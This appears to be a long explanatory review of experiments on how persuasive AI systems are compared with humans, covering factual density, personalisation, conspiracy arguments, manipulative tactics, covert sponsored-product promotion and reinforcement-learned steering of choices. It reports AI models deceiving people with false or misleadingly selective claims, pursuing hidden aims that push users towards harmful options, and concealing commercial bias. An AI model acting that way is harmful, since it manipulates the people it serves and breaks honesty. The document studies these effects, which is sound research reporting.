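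The tie may also overstate human knowledge, because there were only ten issues and the experts could research them beforehand. If the targets could have raised any subject, the throttled AI might have won.

Other features of the trial also held the humans back. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and they also stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for the target's reply. Debaters therefore could not paste in prepared paragraphs or start on their next point early. In a real campaign they could do both, and the AI would lose much of its advantage in volume on any issue they had prepared for. The trial measured the AI's 4.6-point lead against debaters who had to compose every sentence on the spot.

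Typing also slowed the human debaters. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so in the 92 seconds it took to type 51 words, a debater could have spoken about 230. An AI would need nearly two minutes to speak its 294-word message aloud. In spoken conversation the two would deliver words at much the same rate, and the AI could convey more only by fitting more into each sentence. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, and acknowledge that humans might do better or worse in person. They also cite experiments in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and attentive listening added nothing, so a human face may help less than people expect.

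Comparing the AI with the random laypeople reveals more about the targets' own defences. These persuaders came from the same recruitment website as the targets, so they were probably about as intelligent on average. They moved opinions by around 5 points, compared with about 13 for the AI. However, all the targets had agreed to take part, and all the persuaders were strangers to them. The researchers warn that the AI's lead may not extend to a persuader the listener knows and trusts, such as the resident's brother.

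They also doubt that many people would give an AI 14 minutes of attention without being paid. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) found that a chatbot that slipped arguments into everyday use for eight weeks moved opinions about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the targets back. The median time since their conversations was ten months for the first two experiments and five months for the one with canvassers.

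| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation (points) | Effect at follow-up (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 |

Ten months later, about 15% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans'. The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and the people who answered it may differ from those who didn't, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the steep fall in both effects.

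About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children. By then, the researchers could not detect any effect of the earlier conversation on how much they gave.

An AI that talked with the undecided resident the evening before the vote on the main street might well move her further than a champion debater could. If it had talked with her the previous winter instead, most of the effect would probably have faded by polling day, unless it talked with her again.

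## Experiments that vary facts and personal data

In the trial against champion debaters, throttling the AI reduced its factual claims but also slowed its replies, so we can't be sure how much of its lead it lost because it used fewer facts. A cleaner test compares two versions of an AI that differ only in what they say or what they know about the target. These experiments can show how much a particular advantage influences the target, but not whether the AI would beat a human, because they include no human rival.

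### Nineteen models and 707 issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) reports three experiments that drew about 77,000 responses from adults in the UK. Each participant talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The newest models were GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both from early 2025 and since replaced.

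A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them almost 3 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers then varied the AI's instructions, its training, its size and the personal data it received.

| Change to the AI | Added effect (points) | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 | 8.3 |
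| Choosing each reply with a scoring model, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a scoring model, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Ten times more computing power in the original training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Personal data about the target | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Further training on successful conversations, open models | 0.3, may be zero | 7.3 |

To build the scoring model, or reward model, the researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move the other person's opinion. The model learned from results, so nobody had to work out what makes a reply persuasive. At every turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this help, a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. Training a model to imitate 9,000 of the most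 persuasive conversations had no detectable effect.

The paper's summary gives the best case, that post-training raised persuasiveness by "as much as 51%". The average gain from the scoring model across the two open models was about 32% (2.3 points on top of 7.3).

Size mattered less than training. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large but released seven months apart, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. The researchers' fitted line predicts a gain of only 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A developer can therefore make a model considerably more persuasive without making it bigger. However, OpenAI's retraining may also have improved the model's reasoning, so the two versions may not have been equally intelligent.

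### What the count of claims explains

The instruction to use facts worked best of the eight strategies the researchers tried. The next best was 1.4 points more effective than the plain instruction. Two strategies did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, the method that Broockman and Kalla's canvassers used in Miami. Human canvassers had needed stories as well as arguments, whereas the AI did best with facts. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may find an AI less empathic, in which case the same method would work less well for an AI than for a person.

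Conversations with more fact-checkable claims were more persuasive. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a persuasive effect about 0.3 points larger. Claim density explained 44% of the variation in effect across all the AI versions the researchers tested, and 75% across the commercial models.

Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions. *Weaponising AI* (Olejnik, 2026) reports this as 44% of "persuasive impact", which can be misread as meaning that facts produced 44% of an 8-point shift. The researchers also randomly assigned the instructions rather than the number of claims, and an AI told to use evidence may change its tone and structure too.

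Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with the best combination of model, instructions, training and personal data would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for the average version they tested. Among people who disagreed at the start, it would move opinions by 26.1 points. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6. At 0.3 points per claim, the 17 extra claims would account for roughly 5 of the 6.5 extra points, leaving about 1.5 that the number of claims doesn't explain.

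The scoring model, however, added 2.3 points to the open models but only about 1.15 claims per conversation, which would be worth 0.35 points at the same rate. Most of the gain must have come from something else, unless a claim is worth far more to a weak model than to a strong one. The scoring model may have picked better facts, ordered them better, or detected moments when the person was ready to concede. Practice at persuasion therefore seems to give an advantage beyond the number of claims made.

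### More facts, less accurate

Overall, 81% of the AI's claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate overall than the less persuasive August 2024 version.

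In the most persuasive combination, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. That combination also produced four times as many claims, so a listener would hear about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, instead of 5 and 1.

David Rand, who worked on the study, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that an AI asked for ever more facts will "run out of good ones". *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, gives the same explanation and stresses that the results do not show false claims to be more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told one Llama model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. But this raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is too small a change to learn much from.

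Of these changes, only size gave the AI new knowledge of the issues. The instruction to use facts made the same model state more of what it already knew or could invent. A larger model knows more but usually also reasons better, so it is unclear how much of the 1.6-point gain from a tenfold increase in size came from knowledge. The experiments therefore measure the effect of stating more information, which overlaps with the effect of knowing more but isn't the same.

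### Taking the facts away

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tried the opposite change in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before three national elections, they had an AI argue for one of the two leading candidates. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

In the United States, 2,306 people took part in an experiment about two months before the 2024 presidential election. An AI that discussed policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. Likely Harris voters moved 1.51 points towards Trump, according to Waldron (2026) in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, an account from Cornell University, where one of the senior researchers works. Gabriela Czarnek, another of the researchers, gives that figure as 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots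 can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that discussing policy worked better than discussing the candidates' personalities, and that about a third of the effect lasted a month.

The effects were much larger elsewhere. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the AI moved supporters of the other side by about 10 points. It also had double-digit effects in Massachusetts, where people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Kalla and Broockman found a similar pattern for human canvassers, who had little effect in American general elections and more on ballot measures. This may be because most Americans had heard a great deal about Trump by 2024, while probably few had heard much about psychedelics policy.

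The researchers then barred the AI from citing facts and data, and its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. A 78% reduction would shrink an effect of 10 points to about 2.

Removing facts thus reduced the AI's persuasiveness far more than the instruction to use them increased it in the British experiments, where the gain was 27%. Both results make sense if the first few facts persuade the most. In the trial against expert persuaders, too, each doubling of the number of claims added about the same amount of persuasion, so each extra claim added less. A human advocate with six good facts about parking would then already have much of the benefit, and an AI with sixty would get less than ten times as much.

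The ban may also exaggerate how much facts persuade. Suppose the resident asks what happened to shops in other towns and the AI replies with generalities about community. She gets no facts, and she also sees it dodge her question. A human who refused to give evidence would probably be less persuasive for the same reason.

Lin and colleagues conclude, in a passage that Olejnik quotes, that the AI persuaded people "by politely providing relevant facts and evidence" and not by skilled manipulation. Their analysis of 27 rhetorical strategies supports the claim about facts and evidence. But the researchers had told the AI to be respectful and fact-based, and it rarely tried anger, social pressure or testimonials, so the study provides little evidence about how well those tactics would work.

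### Arguing for something false

If facts persuade, we might expect the side with the truth to have an advantage, because it has more of them. Costello and colleagues measured this in their conspiracy experiments. Participants chose the conspiracy theories, and a fact-check rated 91% of them false. The experiments had no control conversation, because earlier experiments with the same method had found almost no change in belief among people who discussed something else. The figures below are changes in belief on a 0–100 scale.

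| AI persuader | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was on average about as good at spreading a theory as at refuting it. Its safeguards made no clear difference. In the first experiment, however, large changes in belief were more common among people who heard the case against their theory: 16% of them moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

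Instructing the AI to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against it about the same. Part of the reduction came from the 15% or so of conversations in which the AI was supposed to argue for the theory but never really did. Often it began by laying out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its arguments had 64% of the effect they had without the instruction.

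It could do that because true statements can mislead. When GPT-4o argued for a theory without the instruction, the most accurate quarter of its conversations still raised belief by about 11 points. The AI emphasised suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them.

Among the newer models, 41% of Claude's claims in favour of the theories were false, as were 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. All three still persuaded people, so an AI could persuade with claims that were mostly false. Making more false claims did not help, since Claude had the largest effect of the three and Gemini the smallest. GPT-5.2, however, usually argued against the theory whatever its instructions were, and people it was supposed to convince ended up believing the theory 14 points less.

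These results show that the AI's information advantage includes the ability to quickly produce specific claims that sound checkable, even if they are false. A persuader needs knowledge only if it has to tell the truth, and the accuracy instruction shows how much weaker a false case becomes under that rule. A human can invent claims too, but would have trouble typing a dozen consistent ones in a few minutes.

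Afterwards, the researchers told participants when the AI had misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims one by one in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

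People's willingness to change their minds back is encouraging, but the correction had strong advantages. It came immediately, from a source that knew exactly which claims were false, and it included an admission that the first AI had been deceiving them. The main-street resident would get a similar correction only if a rival read her chat and replied the same evening.

Participants were also more careful about what they would repeat than about what they believed. In the last experiment, they drafted social media posts before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that share much less, although Claude and Grok had shifted private belief towards the theory at least as much as away from it.

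### From opinions to signatures

Changing people's opinions may also do little to change their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the welfare of pigs. The two experiments produced 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and an email address.

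Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also raised the average donation to the organisation behind the petition by 8 pence.

Facts about the issue had their usual effect on opinions. In the first experiment, the instruction to provide facts raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, while a random selection of other persuasive instructions raised it by 0.07. But the effects on signing were similar, with an increase of about 12 points for the instruction to provide facts and about 13 for the others.

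The second experiment compared eight strategies directly. Presenting facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and asking them for a series of growing commitments added 20.6. An AI free to combine all the strategies increased signatures the most, by 23.7 points.

Across the different versions of the AI, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing, but the estimates are so imprecise that a moderate link could easily exist. The first experiment had 15 versions and a correlation of 0.05, for which a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about −0.47 to 0.55. The second had eight versions and a correlation of 0.18, with an interval of about −0.60 to 0.79. Participants' reports of how much they had learned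 are more informative. In the first experiment, these had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in opinion and −0.15 with signing.

The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and it gained signatures mainly among people who did. For example, someone who thinks a main street should stay open needs a reason to think otherwise, while someone who already wants it closed needs a reminder to vote.

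Information may well be the AI's main advantage in changing minds, then, but it probably isn't its main advantage in getting supporters to act. Facts about the issue helped get people to sign, but almost every other approach worked as well or better. A neighbour can ask somebody what time they plan to vote without knowing any facts about the issue, so an AI's advantage over her in that kind of persuasion would lie mostly in how many people it could ask.

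One result complicates this view. The AI also beat professional canvassers at raising money, and it had been instructed to use facts about what a donation achieves. Hackenburg and colleagues chose that tactic because earlier research had found it effective at getting people to act, and they knew that information about the issue might not have that effect. What the facts are about may matter more than how many the AI uses.

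Signing a petition takes a minute, and participants donated money the researchers had supplied. Neither experiment shows which tactics would get someone to make a significant sacrifice.

### Knowing the subject and knowing the person

Information includes facts about the resident as well as facts about parking, but facts about the resident have added surprisingly little to persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, the largest test so far, personal data added 0.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method of personalisation added more than 1 point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, that messages fitted to the target were not clearly better than a generic one. Salvi and colleagues' corrected analysis of the timed debates is too imprecise to show whether personal data made a difference.

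Personalisation can help only if different people respond best to different arguments. Salvi and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether they do. If the figures on shop takings are the best argument for nearly everyone, knowing the resident's age and job will not help the AI find a better one.

A simple model makes the condition exact. Suppose an AI can choose among eight arguments that are equally good on average. A given person's response to each one differs from the average by a random amount with a standard deviation of s points, and the AI's prediction of that difference has a correlation of r with the truth. If the differences follow a bell curve and are independent, choosing the argument with the best prediction gains

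1.42 × r × s points,

where 1.42 is the average of the highest of eight draws from a standard normal distribution. If s is 2 points, perfect prediction would gain 2.8 points. A correlation of 0.15 would gain 0.43, the amount that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. But perfect prediction would also gain 0.43 if s were only 0.3.

Under the first explanation, people respond to arguments in much the same way, so better data will never make personalisation powerful. Under the second, people respond differently but today's data predict the differences badly, so an AI that knew more about each person could gain several times as much from personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the first explanation, and their result fits it but cannot rule out the second.

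The AI had access to the person's starting opinion and their written explanation of it. Some versions also used nine demographic and political facts, including ideology and party, and one version used all of these data to train the scoring model and to choose replies. A person's own reasons for an opinion ought to be more useful than basic demographics, so the objection that researchers have tested only basic demographics does not apply to this study.

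The comparison may still understate how much knowing a person helps a persuader, because the AI without personal data soon learned about people from what they said. In a conversation of seven exchanges, the resident will soon mention that her mother cannot walk far, and any competent persuader will then talk about disabled parking, whether or not it had a file on her. The experiments measured what a file adds to what people reveal in conversation. A file should help more in a single advert or letter, where the target cannot reply, although Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from tailored messages.

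The experiments also did not test what a close friend would know, or what a chatbot might learn over a year, such as what the resident is ashamed of, whom she trusts, and which arguments have changed her mind before. Knowing which arguments have worked on her would be the most direct way to raise r in the formula. A more capable model might also guess such things without being told.

Personal data may be more useful for choosing whom to approach than for choosing what to say. Costello and colleagues estimated that the gap between arguing for a conspiracy theory and arguing against it was 17.5 points among the hardest quarter of participants to move and 39.1 among the easiest quarter. Age, race and politics did not reliably predict who was in which group, but people who trusted AI were easier to move, and those who used it often were harder to move. A campaign might therefore gain more from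 knowing which people trust chatbots than from knowing their ages and party memberships, much as Working America gained by concentrating on voters who had responded to its canvassers.

In these experiments, the researchers also assigned the policy the AI had to argue for, so it could choose only its arguments. Johnson's knowledge of the other senators was valuable because he could change what he offered them. Knowing about the resident's mother may not help an AI find a better argument against closing the street, but it would help a persuader who could promise her a parking permit.

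## Experiments on biases, emotional tactics and repeated contact

An AI has a lot of information about how human judgement goes wrong, in addition to facts about parking and the resident. A developer can give it a list of manipulative tactics or train it on records of what has worked. It can also talk with one person for weeks and become familiar to them. Researchers have tested all of these, though not equally well.

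### A hidden aim, with and without a list of tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people three imaginary decisions each, either about purchases or about emotional problems. For one purchase, a fitness tracker, participants read what the buyer needed and saw four options, only one of them good. The others were a suspiciously cheap tracker available only on pre-order, one with more features than needed and a price over budget, and one with a low price but a subscription that made it cost more in the end. The emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend, came with one constructive way of coping and three unhelpful ones, such as self-blame.

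Participants rated the options, talked with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. One group had a neutral agent that tried to help. A second group's agent had the hidden aim of promoting one of the bad options. A third group's agent had the same aim and a list of 11 psychological tactics, including flattery, false urgency and guilt trips. The table shows how often participants switched to a harmful option.

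| Agent | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the paper's results and detailed tables. Its abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two purchase figures, which don't match the rest of the paper.

The hidden aim clearly made a difference, but the list of tactics had no detectable effect. That is weak evidence that tactics don't work, because the groups were so small. With 38 people in each of the two manipulative groups for purchases, there were 114 decisions per group. If we treat those decisions as independent, the 1.8-point difference has a standard error of

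√(0.614 × 0.386/114 + 0.596 × 0.404/114) ≈ 0.065,

or 6.5 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 14 points in favour of the plain hidden aim to 11 points in favour of the tactics. The true difference would have to be about 18 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Pooling purchases with emotional problems narrows the interval to between −10 and 8 points. Even that is too optimistic, since three decisions by the same person tend to resemble one another.

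The two manipulative agents were also more alike than their labels suggest. Both earned 100 points for getting the participant to prefer the hidden target, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the best one. Both had the participant's scores on a short personality test and instructions to consider the associated weaknesses before choosing a strategy. GPT-4o would also have known about flattery without a list. The experiment therefore shows that a list added little to an AI that was already trying to exploit people, but not how well the AI would have done without any knowledge of human weaknesses.

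The tactics may have made the AI's manipulation easier to notice. Asked for their general impressions, 11 of the 38 people who discussed purchases with the tactical agent mentioned signs that it was steering them. Five of 38 did so with the agent that had only a hidden aim, and nobody did with the neutral one. Chance could explain the gap between five and 11. Sabour and colleagues did not ask directly about ulterior motives, so other participants may have had suspicions they never mentioned. In both groups that talked with a manipulative agent, most people still called it helpful.

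### A larger test of manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar comparison with Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies, with a total of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, or a choice between two investment funds or two food supplements. About a third read one-sided information cards. Another third talked with an AI that had a covert goal, and the rest talked with an AI that also had instructions to use manipulative cues such as false urgency and appeals to fear and guilt.

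The next table is calculated from the paper's participant counts. "Reversed" means that someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint of the scale. "Strengthened" means that someone who was neutral or already leaning the right way moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with covert goal | AI with covert goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
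| Policy, reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Investment, reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Supplement, reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Supplement, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

The researchers also measured two kinds of action for each topic, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. That made 12 comparisons between the two versions of the AI. The tactics made a statistically significant difference in three, all measures of opinion: the strengthening of investment choices and both supplement outcomes. They made no detectable difference to any action.

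This is much better evidence than the smaller study provided. For reversed investment choices, the tactics added 2.8 points, with an interval of roughly −3 to 9, so a gain of 10 or more is unlikely.

The 14-point gain for supplements is harder to dismiss, but the tactics themselves may not have caused it. Permission to manipulate may simply have made the AI's conversation livelier. Without the tactics, the AI did no better than the cards at reversing people's opinions and worse at strengthening them. People found this version repetitive and rated its knowledge 2.78 out of 5, compared with 3.32 for the version with tactics. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model stick closely to its instructions on health, which made the conversation dull.

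Unlike the tactical version, the version with only a covert goal also had instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Any advantage of the tactical version could therefore come partly from greater freedom to mislead.

The AI did follow its instructions to manipulate. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. More than tripling the rate of manipulation made almost no difference to how many people changed their minds. The rates are approximate because another AI counted the cues. That AI agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set.

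Some cues may persuade people while others backfire. Conversations in which the AI appealed to fear or guilt tended to be less persuasive, and those in which it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on people and institutions around the participant tended to be more persuasive. But the AI chose when to use each cue. If it appealed to guilt mainly when participants were resisting, guilt would look ineffective even if it helped a little.

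The researchers did not ask participants whether they had noticed any manipulation. The closest measure is participants' rating of how balanced and objective the AI was, which fell from 3.70 to 3.50 out of 5 in the policy conversations when the AI had the tactics. Most people apparently either missed the extra manipulation or didn't hold it against the AI.

These results are consistent with other research. When governments applied textbook psychology, the average nudge had a real but small effect, and British researchers found that instructing a language model to use facts worked better than instructing it to use other persuasive strategies. Language models can already appeal to people to some extent without being given a list of tactics, so naming the tactics adds little.

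### Choosing a book with a biased adviser

People may be easier to influence when they ask an AI for help with a choice than when they know it is arguing for something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They used five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

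A computer marked a random fifth of the books shown to each reader as sponsored. In the search group, sponsored books appeared at the top of the results. The other readers talked with a chatbot, which either placed sponsored books first with neutral descriptions or actively promoted them. Some versions of the promoting chatbot came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and others had instructions to hide what they were doing.

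| How readers chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, with instructions to hide the promotion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows the average share of sponsored books among those a reader named as promoted. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero.

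A reader who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. If the readers whom the chatbot failed to influence chose at that rate, it must have influenced about 51% of all readers for 61% to pick a sponsored book (0.51 + 0.2 × 0.49 ≈ 0.61). Only 22.3% said they had noticed any bias, so even if the chatbot had influenced all of them, more than half of the readers it influenced would have missed the bias.

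Hiding the promotion cut the share of people who noticed bias to 14.6%, but it also halved the chatbot's effect, from about 41 points above chance to 21. The labels reduced the effect by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Both comparisons are a little less reliable because the researchers recruited the labelled and hidden groups about two weeks after the others.

The chatbots promoted sponsored books largely by neglecting the others. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. They included caveats about the other books far more often, and summarized them flatly without giving a reason to read them. They rarely made outright false claims. A chatbot working for a car park operator could likewise give the resident a vivid paragraph on the shops that would lose customers and one dull sentence on cleaner air.

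Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot used more caveats and flat summaries against the alternatives. Fitting the pitch to the reader's stated tastes also predicted success. But the models chose their own tactics in response to each conversation, so these links may not be causal. For example, a reader with no firm preferences might give the chatbot more room to use the tactics and also be easier to steer.

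This experiment shows how much an adviser gains by controlling what people see, the same power the prosecutor had over the judge. It does not isolate the effect of knowing about biases, because the researchers asked readers not to look the books up elsewhere, and a bookseller describing the same five titles might steer customers just as well.

The choice also mattered little to most readers. At the end they could swap their book, which cost $7.40 on average, for $1, and only 30% to 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created genuine conviction, because readers kept promoted books as often as ones they had found by searching. But most took the dollar, and it is probably easier to change which of five novels someone picks than a vote they care about.

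After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of readers who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the promotion groups. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which could be due to chance. People seem to mind more when they learn that an apparent adviser was trying to sell them something.

### Learning which moves work

Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan showed in 2020 that an algorithm can learn from people's choices what to do next to somebody who has, for example, just chosen blue twice and won once. Textbooks describe only tendencies that people share on average. According to *AI can now learn to manipulate human behaviour*, an account from CSIRO, the Australian science agency where the team worked, the system combined a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, with deep reinforcement learning, which improves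 by trial and error.

In one experiment, players repeatedly clicked on one of two coloured boxes to win pretend money. The algorithm decided on each turn whether either box would pay, and its goal was to make players click on a particular box. It had to put the same number of rewards in both, so it couldn't win just by making its target more generous. The training went like this:

1. People played the game without anyone trying to steer them, and the researchers recorded their choices and rewards.
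2. The researchers trained a recurrent network to predict each player's next choice from everything that had happened so far. This network could then stand in for a human player.
3. A second network played the game many times against this simulated player. It scored whenever the simulated player chose the target box, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to repeat the moves that led to high scores.
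4. The trained second network then played against new people.

The new players chose the target box about 70% of the time, when an even split would be 50%.

Suppose, for example, that the red and blue boxes offer the same total reward and blue is the target. A player who has just won on blue will almost certainly click it again, so the algorithm can place one of red's rewards on that turn, when he is unlikely to collect it. It can save blue's rewards for turns when he seems likely to switch, so that blue seems luckier to him.

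The algorithm did well in two other games. In one, it ordered symbols on a screen so that people made almost 25% more mistakes about when to press a button. In the other, it managed money that players invested with it, and learned either to keep as much as possible or to share it fairly.

This is some of the clearest evidence that a persuader can exploit people who are more intelligent than it is. The algorithm could do nothing outside its game, including hold a conversation. Nobody gave it a theory of human bias, and it may have used patterns that have no name. It won because it had data on how people respond and could train on a simulated person as many times as needed.

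The games suited the AI, however, because it controlled every reward, players had nothing else to go on, and it received the result of each move at once. A chatbot has an almost unlimited choice of replies and may never get feedback on whether the resident voted as it advised. The nearest equivalent in conversation is the scoring model that Hackenburg's team used to choose replies, which made them only modestly more persuasive. Some of that gain may also have come from clearer explanations, since the scoring model learned to favor whatever persuaded people, whether or not the reply exploited a weakness.

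Shopping would give a developer quicker feedback than politics, because each sale is a measurable result. The chatbots in the book experiment strongly influenced people with a single instruction and no training on sales, so the experiment doesn't show how much more influence they could have after training on a million sales.

### A month of conversation

Time also lets a persuader build a relationship with someone. The UK AI Security Institute's post *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review of two years of its research on influence, describes a study of about 2,000 adults who talked with AI models for four weeks. Some models were warmer towards people than others. Over the month, participants liked the conversations less but grew more attached to the AI.

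In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025), a researcher at the institute, describes people seeking more AI companionship while enjoying it less, and calls the pattern addiction-like. People became most attached to models that sought a relationship moderately, so making a chatbot as affectionate as possible would not produce the most attached users. Perhaps people find extreme warmth from a machine false or tiring.

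Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* that a review of 12 studies found that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence does not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. It is therefore safer to describe the four-week result as a growing wish to return to the AI than as attachment or addiction.

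That wish still matters for persuasion, because unlimited time helps an AI persuade people only if they keep talking to it after the novelty wears off. The study suggests that some people will keep coming back even when they enjoy the conversations less, which would give the AI more chances to raise the subject of the main street.

The four-week result does not show whether attachment to an AI makes people easier to persuade, though. The resident might look forward to her evening chat and still ignore everything the AI says about parking. A direct test would give people a month with a warm or a cool model, have both models argue the same case, and compare how much people's opinions changed.

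Other evidence on repeated contact is mixed. After a week of friendly messages, people trusted an AI more than a human stranger, but eight weeks of arguments inserted into everyday chatbot conversations had little effect on political views. Familiarity could even work against a persuader who is found out, if people react as the book readers did when they learned about the sponsorship.

### What a human rival could copy

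Training on outcomes is the best supported of these ways to exploit human weaknesses. It is also an advantage the AI has over a human advocate, who cannot rehearse hundreds of thousands of times against a realistic simulation of the resident. Even if larger trials find that a list of tactics adds a few points, it would give the AI little advantage over the advocate, because he can read the list too.

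The evidence that AI can learn to exploit people still comes from simple games and modest gains in conversation. A stronger test would compare a chatbot trained on thousands of real outcomes with the same model before that training, with both under the same length limits and equally free to make false claims.

A month of evening chats would give an AI little advantage over the resident's brother, who has known her for decades. It is unknown how much such a relationship would change her vote.

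## Whether more capable models persuade better

An AI that reasons about as well as a person will surpass that level if its developer keeps improving it. If persuasiveness rises steeply with general capability, superior reasoning will soon matter more than speed and information. But if persuasiveness barely rises, the AI's advantage comes mostly from speed and information, which a fairly modest model could already have.

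### One message from each of 24 models

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether more capable models write more persuasive short messages. They had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and showed them to 25,982 people. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), the smallest models had roughly 70 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The largest were the leading models of early 2024.

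Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size added about the same amount. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model with 1 billion parameters moves readers by 5 points and each tenfold increase adds 1 point. Going from 5 to 6 points then takes 9 billion more parameters, and going from 7 to 8 takes 900 billion more. The real curve was also very flat among the largest models. The first version of the paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), describes the best models as "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller.

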